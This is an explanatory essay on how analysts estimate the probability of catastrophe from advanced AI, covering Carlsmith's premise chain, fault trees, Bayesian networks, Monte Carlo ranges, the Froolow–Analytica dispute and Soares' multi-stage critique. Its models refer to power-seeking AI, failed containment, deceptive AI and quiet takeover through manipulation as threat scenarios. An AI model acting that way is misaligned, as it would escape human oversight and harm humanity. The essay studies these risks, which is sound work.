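AI progress has since made the "by 2070" in that first premise outdated. *AI 2027*, for example, forecasts that AI will outperform teams of the best human researchers in 2027. An earlier arrival affects the other numbers as well as the 65%, because they were conditional on the systems becoming feasible at *some* point before 2070. Replacing only the 65% with something close to 100% would give just under 8%, but would miss two effects. Carlsmith's 40% partly reflected the thought that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety, and most of that time disappears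 if the systems arrive in the 2020s. An early arrival also leaves four more decades for the later steps to happen before the deadline. Both effects raise the total, though evidence about how hard present systems are to control could raise or lower it.

### Fault trees

Carlsmith's chain has one route to catastrophe. A *fault tree* can have many. The analyst puts the catastrophe at the top and works down through its possible causes, joining them with gates. An AND gate is conjunctive, so the upper event needs all the events below it, and an OR gate is disjunctive, so it needs only one. For two independent events with probabilities p and q:

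AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds humans and then takes control. Near the top are six conditions, all of them necessary:

- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
- Humans build a "seed AI" that is able to start the process.
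- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Further down, the tree branches into alternatives. The seed AI could have a new design, copy a human brain, or be something else. Copying a brain requires people to scan it, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation, so those three events are joined by an AND gate. The "something else" branches serve the same purpose as the row for unimagined scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's table.

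Barrett and Baum did not assign any probabilities, because they thought many of the inputs were too uncertain to quantify without a lot more research. Assigning them would have taken considerable work, since one part of the tree has 30 bottom-level events, covering three approaches to making an AI's goals safe, five ways each could fail, and two periods in which the failure could occur.

Barrett and Baum were also unsure whether some gates should be AND or OR. They marked these gates "AND/OR?" and suggested calculating the tree for every combination, perhaps with a probability on each. For example, one part of the tree has four safety measures that developers could build into a seed AI, and it is unclear whether any one of them would be enough or the AI would need all four. Suppose each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing. If any one is enough, safety fails only when all four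 fail, so the probability of failure is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the AI needs all four, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

It is easy to choose the wrong gate without noticing. Their own text first describes containment as failing if limits on the AI's self-improvement *or* restrictions on the finished superintelligence fail. The next sentence restates this as the AI taking off *and* nobody containing it. If each failure has an independent 50% chance, the first version gives 75% and the second gives 25%.

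### A Bayesian network worked by hand

The simple formulas for gates assume that the events are independent, but many events in an AI catastrophe would share causes. A race between developers could make them more likely to deploy a dangerous system and also less willing to shut it down afterwards. A Bayesian network represents this with arrows, which run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. Each variable's table covers every combination of its direct causes, or *parents*. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

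P(X₁, ..., Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × ... × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Here is an invented network with three yes-or-no variables. A race affects both deployment and loss of control, and deployment affects loss of control.

| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race each other | None | 0.50 |
| Someone deploys a dangerous system | Race | 0.60 |
| Someone deploys a dangerous system | No race | 0.20 |
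| Humans lose control | Race, system deployed | 0.50 |
| Humans lose control | No race, system deployed | 0.10 |
| Humans lose control | No system deployed, with or without a race | 0 |

Humans can lose control in two ways:

- With a race: 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.15
- Without a race: 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.01

The total is 0.16, or 16%.

Now suppose an analyst models the same situation as two steps, deployment and then loss of control. The probability of deployment is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.40. For the second step, they might reason that a race is as likely as not, average 0.50 and 0.10, and get 0.30. Their total would be 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%, which is too low because deployment is evidence of a race. Races account for 0.30 of the 0.40, so once somebody has deployed a dangerous system, the probability of a race rises from 50% to 75%. The right number for the second step is therefore 0.75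 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.40, and the total is 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%, as before.

Carlsmith warned about this mistake, in which an estimator fails to take the earlier premises fully into account. A chain gives the right answer if its conditional probabilities are right, but the network makes it easier to get them right because the analyst can estimate them separately for a world with a race and a world without one.

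An *influence diagram* is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions. If a government could sign a treaty that certainly prevented the race, the risk in this example would fall from 16% to 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. This calculation is valid only if the arrows represent causes, because preventing the race wouldn't lower the risk if the two were merely correlated. Barrett and Baum similarly added decisions to their fault tree, including whether to set up review boards for risky research. Such boards might work better against large dedicated projects than against an AI that emerges from existing networks.

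### The cost of adding causes

The tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no parent needs two probabilities, one for each state of the parent. Every further parent doubles the number, so k parents require 2ᵏ probabilities and five parents require 2⁵ = 32. (The probability of "no" is always one minus the probability of "yes", so it needs no separate estimate.)

Carlsmith gives his sixth and last premise a 95% probability if the first five are all true. His calculation leaves out any catastrophe in the other 31 combinations of true and false for those five premises, so it needs only six numbers and its total is a lower bound.

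Few experts could carefully estimate 32 probabilities for one variable. Modellers can reduce the table to five numbers by assuming that each cause triggers the effect independently, with its own probability, as under an OR gate. But this assumption rules out causes that are dangerous only in combination, such as a capable AI system and a careless operator.

Standard networks also can't contain loops. Suppose a race makes deployment more likely and deployment intensifies the race. Each event has a probability of 0.9 if the other happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. Multiplying the table entries gives 0.81 for both events, 0.81 for neither, and 0.01 for each of the two mixed cases. These add up to 1.64, but the probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to 1. Without loops, the analyst can start with the variables that have no parents and work forwards, and the total always comes to 1.

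Carlsmith expects early accidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, which would change how developers behave before the next accident. A modeller can represent this feedback by giving each variable a copy for each year, so that the race in 2027 affects deployment in 2027, which affects the race in 2028. Every extra year adds another set of tables. In his chain, Carlsmith instead includes these reactions in his estimates of whether the damage reaches a trillion dollars and whether it spreads from there.

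### What the MTAIR project finished

In 2021 a group of researchers began publishing a diagram of this kind for the whole debate about advanced AI, extending a map of disagreements that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had drawn in 2019. Their summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers paths to highly capable AI, how suddenly capabilities might grow, whether training produces systems with their own goals, how safety research could help, and how humans might lose control.

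An arrow in the diagram means that information about one question should change a person's answer to another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, whether advanced AI will act like an agent bears on whether it would try to modify itself. That bears on how fast its abilities could grow, and therefore on the risk of catastrophe. Two people who disagree about the risk can follow the arrows back to find which earlier questions they answer differently.

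The group finished this qualitative map and a first software version of it. In 2021, its work on collecting probabilities from experts and calculating the risk of each catastrophe was still mostly at the planning stage. The 2022 report describes software that "can incorporate probability estimates", but not a model that experts have filled in. A 2021 demonstration came closer by combining Carlsmith's premises with outside evidence, such as how often new technologies transform society. For most of the map, though, readers can see which questions affect which others but not how much.

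### Extracting models from written arguments

Building such models by hand is slow. In his thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to have language models do it. Its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that MTAIR's approach took 200 to 400 hours of expert work per model.

In Meyer's first attempt, about half the variables were subtly wrong, some arrows pointed backwards, the probabilities had no clear connection to the text, and repeated runs gave different structures. He then split the task into two stages. In the first, a language model reads the text and writes an indented outline, with each effect above its causes. The software turns this outline into a list of questions, one for each probability the network needs. In the second stage, the language model looks for answers in the text, either as explicit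 numbers or as phrases it converts to numbers, such as "very likely" to about 0.85. A person can correct the outline before the second stage.

Translating words into probabilities is a weak point even in simple cases. *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the system's design, uses a textbook example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. In the example, the statement that "we usually don't run the sprinkler" when it rains becomes a 0.01 probability of running it in the rain. Many people would also say "usually" of something that happens nine times out of ten, which would make the probability 0.10.

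*Appendix M* of the thesis reports these results:

- For well-structured arguments, the structure scored 0.75 to 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines how many of the extracted elements are right with how many of the right ones the system found. A perfect score is 1.
- Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers.
- 70% of the probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates.
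- Extraction was 50 to 100 times faster than by hand.

These figures are provisional. The appendix doesn't say how many texts they come from, and the design chapter describes comprehensive validation as future work.

It is also unclear what a correct extraction would be. *Appendix N* describes a test in which Johannes and Jelena Meyer independently extracted models by hand from a paper on how present and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. They agreed on about 85% of the main causal relationships, but their probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.6. Software can't do much better than this if the text doesn't specify the probabilities.

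Errors of 0.15 at each step of a chain can change the total a great deal. If all six of Carlsmith's probabilities were 0.15 lower, his total would be 0.8%, and if they were all 0.15 higher, with the last one capped at 1, it would be 18%. People can also introduce errors when they copy the numbers. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists Carlsmith's premises in its main text with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, and gives the total as 5%. These aren't the probabilities in his report, and they multiply to 6.4%.

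### A model built from earlier estimates

A model from June 2026 uses a *bow-tie* diagram to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The loss of control is in the middle. On the left, a fault tree shows six threats, such as deceptive AI and malicious misuse, and the barriers that might stop each one. The right side shows what could follow and what might limit the harm.

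To calculate the risk from one threat, the modeller multiplies its starting probability by the probability that each barrier fails. Deceptive AI starts at 0.20 and faces three barriers, which fail with probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, so its risk is 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%. The risks from the six threats add up to 12.4%. Adding them assumes no two threats happen together, but treating the threats as independent and using the OR formula gives a similar 11.8%. The published result, 12.8%, is the median of 1,000 calculations with inputs drawn at random from ranges around these values.

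That is close to Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10%, and the model's documentation presents its agreement with earlier estimates as a point in its favour. But many of the model's inputs come from those same estimates. For the 45% failure rate of alignment techniques, which appears under three of the six threats, the documentation cites Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, and a survey of AI researchers. Ord's figure and the survey result are estimates of the overall risk, so they already include the chance that alignment techniques fail, along with everything else that has to go wrong. All three sources appear again in the table that compares the model's result with expert opinion.

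Other inputs draw on reports from RAND and Gladstone AI, a company that assessed AI risks for the US State Department. According to the notes beside many of these inputs, the source contains no direct figure and the value is inferred. The starting probabilities of the six threats affect the result most. Moving them all from the low to the high end of their ranges raises it from about 8% to 18%. The starting probability for recursive self-improvement is 15%, and the sources listed beside it include Carlsmith's 65% for the feasibility of advanced systems and, again, Ord's 1 in 10. Averaging the 12.8% with Carlsmith's and Ord's figures would therefore count some of the same judgements twice.

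## What changes when each input is a range?

Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability, though he called those numbers subjective and unstable. Someone as unsure as he is about the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems could instead say that the right number is probably between 20% and 60%. A *second-order distribution*, which is a probability distribution over what a probability should be, makes this range precise. Analysts base it either on their own doubts or on the spread of experts' answers.

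To carry the ranges through to the result, analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation*:

1. Draw one value at random for each input from its distribution.
2. Compute the model with those values and record the result.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.

Sampling repeatedly from the ranges produces thousands of results instead of one, so anyone quoting a single number has to choose how to summarise them. The choice can matter a great deal for AI risk, where the ranges are wide. In one 2022 essay, two ways of summarising the same results gave 9.6% and 1.6%.

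### How Froolow arrived at 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist who writes as Froolow, entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) in a contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable fund. The fund estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, and said an estimate as low as 3% would change its plans.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities with a strong interest in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises by assuming that advanced AI is invented and adding a question to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately use an AI to cause. The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

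Froolow then used a method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper about alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, and then it multiplies the six answers. Froolow repeated this 5,000 times. About 51% of the resulting risk estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

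The results cluster at the low end because the steps' probabilities are multiplied, so a high draw can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that result.

The headline figure of 1.6% is the *geometric mean of the odds*. To calculate it, Froolow converted each result p into odds, averaged the odds by multiplication, and converted the answer back into a probability:

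oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

average odds = (o₁ × o₂ × ... × oₙ)^(1/n)

A few results very close to zero pull this kind of average down a long way. The median of the same 5,000 results was just under 3%, and the arithmetic mean was about 9.6%. Froolow acknowledged that both were higher and that people could argue for either, but cared more about the whole distribution than about the 1.6%.

Almost all of the drop in estimated risk from 18.7% to 9.6% comes from a change in how the answers are averaged, rather than from the simulation itself. The 18.7% comes from averaging the answers to each question by their odds, which gives extra weight to answers such as 99%. Using the arithmetic mean for each question instead gives six means that multiply to 9.7%, without any simulation.

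Open Philanthropy later took over the contest. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) lists the essay among the third prizes, worth $25,000 each, and notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Three steps worked by hand

To see why the summaries differ so much, suppose a catastrophe requires three steps. For each step, the analyst thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the three are independent.

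| Steps that deserve 0.9 | Chance of this case | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% |

The mean is 1/8 × 72.9% + 3/8 × 8.1% + 3/8 × 0.9% + 1/8 × 0.1% = 12.5%. Using 0.5 for every step instead of a range gives the same number, since 0.5³ is 12.5%. The median is much lower. Half of the cases are at 0.9% or below and half are at 8.1% or above, so any number between those two is a median. Froolow's summary, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 3.2%.

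To see which of these answers the question "how likely is a catastrophe?", imagine eight baskets with 1,000 balls each. One basket contains 729 red balls, three contain 81, three contain 9, and the last contains a single one. A blindfolded person picks a basket and then draws one ball from it. Half of the baskets have nine red balls or fewer, so the person may well have picked a basket with hardly any. But 1,000 of the 8,000 balls are red, and each ball is equally likely to come out, so the chance of drawing red is 12.5%. In general:

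P(catastrophe) = the sum over all cases of P(case) × P(catastrophe | case)

This is the definition of the mean. Froolow's statement that we probably live in a low-risk world is like saying that the person probably picked a basket with few red balls. It can be true even if the overall chance of drawing a red ball is several times higher than the chance of drawing one from a typical basket.

### The reply from the Analytica model

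*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), part of the MTAIR project, makes this argument with Carlsmith's own premises. It uses a model built in Analytica, a program for drawing and simulating influence diagrams. The ranges come from the answers of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report.

Those reviewers disagreed enormously. Their answers implied a median risk of 9.15%, but David Thorstad's implied 0.00002%. Ben Garfinkel wrote in the discussion of *Reviews of Is power seeking AI an existential risk* that his answers implied 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to 2%. He thought the large number of steps might have biased his total downwards. So even one careful person can hold two estimates of the same risk that differ by a factor of about five.

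The modellers fitted a *logit-normal* distribution to the answers for each premise. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but logits can take any value, so an analyst can fit a bell curve to the logits and convert the draws back to probabilities without getting a value outside that range. For example, a bell curve centred on the logit of 40%, with a standard deviation of 1, puts about two thirds of its draws between 20% and 64%.

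The modellers then started from Carlsmith's six numbers and widened the distributions step by step, by the same amount for each premise. With no spread, the result is Carlsmith's 5%. As the spread grows, the median falls to about 0.75% and would keep falling with more spread. The mean falls only very slightly, and only because the modellers held the median of each input fixed. A premise at 95% has much more room to fall than to rise, so widening it lowers its mean. If they had fixed the means instead, the mean of the result would not change.

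If the median were the right measure, becoming less sure about AI would make the world safer, and research that reduced the uncertainty would make it more dangerous. The modellers call this paradox an illusion, and they explain it with the formula for the mean of a product, in which E stands for the mean and cov for the *covariance*, a measure of how far two quantities vary together:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + cov(X, Y)

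If the inputs are independent, their covariance is zero and the mean of their product is the product of their means, however wide the ranges are.

### When the inputs move together

The modellers concede that the covariances are probably not zero, but both their model and Froolow's sampling leave them out. This omission is a more serious problem than the choice of summary because it also affects the mean.

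Suppose one unknown fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, determines all three values in the three-step example, and they are equally likely to be all 0.9 or all 0.1. The probability of catastrophe is then either 72.9% or 0.1%, and its mean rises from 12.5% to 36.5%.

An analyst can reach the same result without ranges by estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps happened, as Carlsmith tried to do. Each step that happens is evidence for the high values, so the three probabilities are 50%, 82% and 89%, and 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36.5%.

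This effect seems to matter in Froolow's data. Random sampling combines one person's answer to the first question with another person's answer to the second, so it breaks any link between them. When Froolow instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers and averaged the products, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3%, compared with 9.6% from the sampling. The geometric mean of the odds rose too, from 1.6% to 2.3%. Some respondents skipped questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but people who were pessimistic about one step seem to have been somewhat pessimistic about others.

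Drawing each answer separately probably also explains an oddity in the Analytica results. The fitted distributions imply a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%, although the actual reviewers' median was 9.15%. Separate draws create simulated experts who are pessimistic about one premise and optimistic about the next. If the six inputs always moved together, they would all reach their medians in the same draw, so widening the ranges would raise the mean but leave the median at Carlsmith's 5%.

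The right amount of correlation is hard to determine. Respondents may lean the same way across questions because they have a consistent view of how AI works, or just because they are pessimistic by temperament, and only the first is a reason to keep the correlation.

### Turning the question around

Whether the median rises or falls also depends on how the analyst sets up the model. Suppose catastrophe will happen *unless* three things go right. Each one's chance of going right is again 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely and independent of the others. The chance that all three go right has the same possible values as in the table, so the probability of catastrophe is 27.1%, 91.9%, 99.1% or 99.9%.

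| | Every input is 0.5 | Every input is 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs three steps: mean | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Catastrophe needs three steps: median | 12.5% | 0.9% to 8.1% |
| Catastrophe unless three things go right: mean | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Catastrophe unless three things go right: median | 87.5% | 91.9% to 99.1% |

Judged by the median, uncertainty looks reassuring in the first model and alarming in the second, but the mean doesn't change in either. Correlation also has the opposite effect in the second model, where perfectly correlated inputs would lower the mean from 87.5% to 63.5%.

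These are two different models of the world, and which is closer to the truth is a separate question about structure. Rewording the first model so that humanity survives if any of the three steps fails to happen would not change any of its results.

### Why the effect is real for the Fermi paradox

Froolow borrowed the sampling method from work on the Fermi paradox, where using ranges does change the answer. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations, N, with the Drake equation, which multiplies uncertain inputs, as Carlsmith's estimate does. Its seven factors include the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life.

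Sandberg and colleagues explain the effect with a toy model. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

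Here too, the mean number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations. But Fermi's puzzle is about the chance of an empty galaxy. If the expected number is N, that chance is approximately e⁻ᴺ, which is close to 1 when N is far below 1 and practically zero when N is 100. Suppose N is either 0 or 200, with equal chances. The mean is still 100, but the galaxy has a 50% chance of being empty. Averaging N before calculating that chance would give practically zero instead.

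Their full model has a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32, with a 52% chance that N is below 1. Lumina, the company that makes Analytica, rebuilt the model and put that chance at 48%. With a single middle value for each factor, the rebuilt model gave 2,000 civilisations and practically no chance that we are alone. Lumina criticised the range for the origin of life as implausibly wide, but under two much less extreme assumptions the chance of being alone was still 17% and 23%. The effect therefore persists, though its size depends heavily on that range.

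*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the difference as one between asking about a quantile (how much of the distribution of N lies below 1) and asking about a mean. In Carlsmith's model, the product of the inputs is already the probability of the event, so averaging over its possible values gives the answer without a further formula like e⁻ᴺ.

A model of AI risk can have the Fermi property if it contains many trials with the same unknown probability. Suppose 100 companies each deploy a system, and each system independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If each system's chance is instead equally likely to be 0% for all of them or 2% for all of them, the average is still 1%, but the overall risk falls to 43%. Here the uncertainty lowers the risk because there is a 50% chance that all 100 systems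 are safe.

### What the spread is good for

The Analytica modellers suggest basing decisions on the mean and using the spread to judge how much new information could change it. In the three-step example, learning that the first step's probability should be 0.9 would raise the estimate from 12.5% to 22.5%, and learning that it should be 0.1 would lower the estimate to 2.5%. A second analyst who is certain that every step's probability should be 0.5 also starts at 12.5%, but no research on those probabilities would change her estimate.

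This affects how the analysts should spend money. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5%. Both analysts would pay for it today. But if the steps are independent, the first analyst has an even chance of learning, after enough research, that the risk is 0.9% or less and the measure is not worth its cost. Only he should be willing to pay something for that research.

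Froolow's most useful advice is for funders to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, starting with whether a misaligned AI that has gained some power could go on to disempower humanity. Respondents who considered themselves experts gave this step a 75.9% probability on average, compared with 57.0% for the whole group. This is the largest single source of the difference between the experts' total of 29.6% and the whole group's 18.7%. Froolow overstates its share by attributing almost all of the difference to it, since putting the experts' 75.9% into the whole group's calculation raises that total only to 24.9%.

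Froolow also argues that funders should prepare a separate strategy for each of the two kinds of world, because a plan made for the average would suit neither. This is good advice if funders can find out which world they are in before they have to act. If they can't, and a measure costs the same in both worlds and prevents the same share of the risk in each, its expected benefit depends only on the mean risk.

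The spread of survey answers is a rough guide to what research could change, because it measures how much respondents disagree. Some of that disagreement may remain whatever experiments are run. And if all 42 respondents had answered 60%, the spread would be zero, but one good experiment might still show that the right number is 5%.

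## What if analysts disagree about the structure itself?

Putting a range around each of Carlsmith's six probabilities assumes that his six questions are the right way to divide the problem. Some reviewers of his report for Open Philanthropy did not accept that. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* includes the reviews in its Analytica model, with blanks where reviewers were reluctant to divide the problem his way. An anonymous academic computer scientist, for example, gave no probability for the difficulty of building safe systems, and objected that the report neglects the links between catastrophes from human misuse of AI and those from misaligned AI. A distribution fitted to the reviewers' answers has to leave out the blanks, so its spread understates how much the reviewers disagreed.

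Researchers who later discussed the Analytica model objected more specifically that Carlsmith's step from a trillion dollars of damage to a takeover fits an escalating attack but poorly describes a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure, or one in which people willingly hand power to a system that seems to work well. Someone who expects a quiet takeover must either give the damage premise a low probability, which makes their overall risk estimate look reassuring, or count the takeover itself as the damage.

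Analysts can also disagree about which catastrophes belong in the model. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the risk of existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI at about 6%, and the risk from all AGI-related catastrophes at about 12%. The other half comes from cases such as AI making other existential dangers worse. Most of the gap between this 12% and Carlsmith's 5% is a difference in scope, though a reader comparing the two figures might mistake it for a disagreement about how AI behaves.

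### Which side gets the long list?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, objected to the structure of Carlsmith's whole argument. For Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise version, he gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Much of the gap between this and Carlsmith's 5% comes from different beliefs about AI. Soares expected advanced AI sooner, for instance, and thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. But he also thought that Carlsmith's method tends to produce a low number whatever the evidence.

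Soares argues that a person who wants to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. With n steps, the total is then close to 1/2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares calls this the *multi-stage fallacy* and gives the example of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump went on to win the nomination.

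The calculation behind the 2% forecast has a flaw, though one surprising win doesn't refute the forecast. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was an exceptional campaigner who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance that he was an ordinary one who would pass each with 40%. His chance of passing the first stage would then be 50%, but his chance of passing all six would be 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 11%, because a candidate who has passed two or three stages is probably the exceptional kind. Soares expects the same of AI. If the first steps on someone's list happen, whatever caused them will probably cause the later ones too, so he thinks the later probabilities should be close to 100%.

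He also found the bias in himself. When he answered all six of Carlsmith's questions quickly, his total came to 69% instead of 77%. An easy check is to ask people for the total directly. Open Philanthropy later paid for a further round of reviews by 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. According to *Reviews of Is power seeking AI an existential risk*, that survey asked them whether multiplying their answers gave a significantly different result from the one they would have given directly. A large gap is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which number to correct.

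Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by restating his premises positively, as ways to avoid catastrophe. Soares replied that this changes nothing, because humanity then survives if *any* of the six things goes well. He wanted a long list on the side of survival. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs all of these to reach 2070 alive:

- at least 20 years to prepare (50%)
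- a fairly easy technical problem (75%)
- a research culture that deals with the problem competently (60%)

He offers these numbers as what a cautious-looking person might say, not as his own estimates. They multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. This model of catastrophe is disjunctive, unlike Carlsmith's conjunctive one, because failure on any one item is enough for disaster.

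### Muddling through

Carlsmith answered that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. A prediction that someone will win the lottery, then be struck by lightning and encounter a shark on New Year's Day does require several unlikely events, so shortening the list would be wrong. If a hidden cause links the steps, as Trump's talent for campaigning did, the analyst should make it a separate premise. Carlsmith thought that a sudden jump in AI capabilities or general incompetence in society's response might be such a cause for AI. But he saw little reason for the technical difficulty of the problem to depend on how soon AI arrives.

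He also pointed out that the survival checklist isn't strictly necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The Analytica modellers call this "muddling through", and note that humanity has never met a clear set of conditions for complete safety in dealing with earlier threats. If m is the chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, then:

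P(catastrophe) = (1 − 0.225) × (1 − m)

| Chance of muddling through, m | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77.5% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 90% | 8% |

The checklist contains no information about m, yet m matters more than anything on it. Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound on the risk, and the 22.5% is a lower bound on survival. Both hold if the risk is anywhere from 5% to 77.5%, so the two calculations don't contradict each other. The dispute is over the cases that neither list covers.

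Carlsmith thinks few catastrophes could happen without his premises being true, since nearly every story of AI takeover involves strong incentives and a hard technical problem. Soares thinks people have little chance of muddling through, because many developers will be able to build dangerous systems and any one of them could end the world. In his view, somebody has to build a safe system in time and use it to stop the others. An analyst who expects several years of visible, limited accidents has much more reason to think that people will improvise a response. The choice between the two structures therefore depends on how an analyst expects AI to develop, and the Analytica modellers think analysts should be uncertain about that choice too.

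Soares has acknowledged that multiplying the separate probabilities on his list of things that have to go right makes survival look too unlikely. The items are correlated, since a society competent enough to manage one is more likely to manage the others. He still put the probability of catastrophe above 90% because he doubted that society would be that competent.

### A race against time

Froolow's second entry in the contest on AI risk changed the structure of Carlsmith's model instead of adding ranges. In Carlsmith's chain, events happen or don't happen, and the only date is the 2070 deadline. Froolow added the possibility that researchers solve *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want, before an AI gets as far as causing a catastrophe. The model works like this:

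1. The computer uses Carlsmith's chain to decide whether each step towards an AI catastrophe happens. The probabilities are fixed at the survey averages, so that any change in the result comes from the new structure.
2. It gives each step a duration, based on dates that the survey respondents had supplied.
3. It does the same for a solution to alignment, and for other disasters such as a pandemic or permanent totalitarian rule.
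4. Whichever finishes first counts, and prevents the others.

Over thousands of runs, the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was 6.7%, compared with 9.8% without the race.

The respondents' median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median for alignment was 2060. If we use only the medians, alignment always comes a few years after catastrophe. The medians don't show that about 20% of the responses put alignment strictly before catastrophe.

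For example, suppose that a catastrophe, if one is coming, is equally likely to arrive in 2040, 2050 or 2060, and that alignment is equally likely to be solved in 2045, 2055 or 2065. Of the nine equally likely pairs of dates, the solution comes first in three: 2045 before 2050, 2045 before 2060, and 2055 before 2060. A third of the catastrophes therefore don't happen, and a risk of 9.8% falls to 6.5%, even though the middle date for a solution is five years after the middle date for a catastrophe.

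The result depends on several assumptions, including that alignment happens in a single step and removes the whole risk. If a solution prevented only half of the later catastrophes, the 9.8% in the small example would fall only to 8.2%. Froolow also assumed that progress on alignment depends on time, but acknowledged that money or expertise might be the real constraint. Another version, in which a reliable test for misaligned AI was enough for success at an early stage, lowered the estimated risk further.

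Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to work. Froolow noted that the race makes much less difference if catastrophe could come soon. Anyone who expects advanced AI within the next few years should therefore expect the race to have a smaller effect than the headline result.

The model may also count the benefit of some safety research twice. Froolow meant the alignment step in the chain to cover only the case where the problem is so easy that it needs no special work, and left harder solutions to the race. But a respondent asked how hard it will be to build safe systems has probably already considered the research people will do before then, as Carlsmith did when he settled on 40%. The race would then subtract the benefit of that research a second time. And part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% isn't good news, because in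 some runs another disaster happened first.

Froolow doesn't claim to have a better model than Carlsmith's in general. Analysts can use a model with dates to estimate the effects of delays, but those estimates can be wrong. With Carlsmith's chain, whoever fills in the numbers has to judge those effects themselves. Froolow's main complaint was that analysts put more effort into estimating parameters than into model structure. A search of AI risk forums found many ways of estimating parameters, including surveys and prediction markets, but only one published structure, Carlsmith's.

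### Weighing rival models

Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for keeping several models. First, different decisions need different models. A regulator checking whether a system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is accurate near the threshold, while someone choosing between safeguards needs one that represents cause and effect well. Second, analysts can learn from comparing the results. If models with different assumptions produce similar results, the answer depends less on those assumptions, and if the results differ, analysts can look for the assumption responsible.

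Agreement between models is reassuring only if they are reasonably independent. The bow-tie model from June 2026 came close to Carlsmith's revised estimate partly because it used his numbers as inputs.

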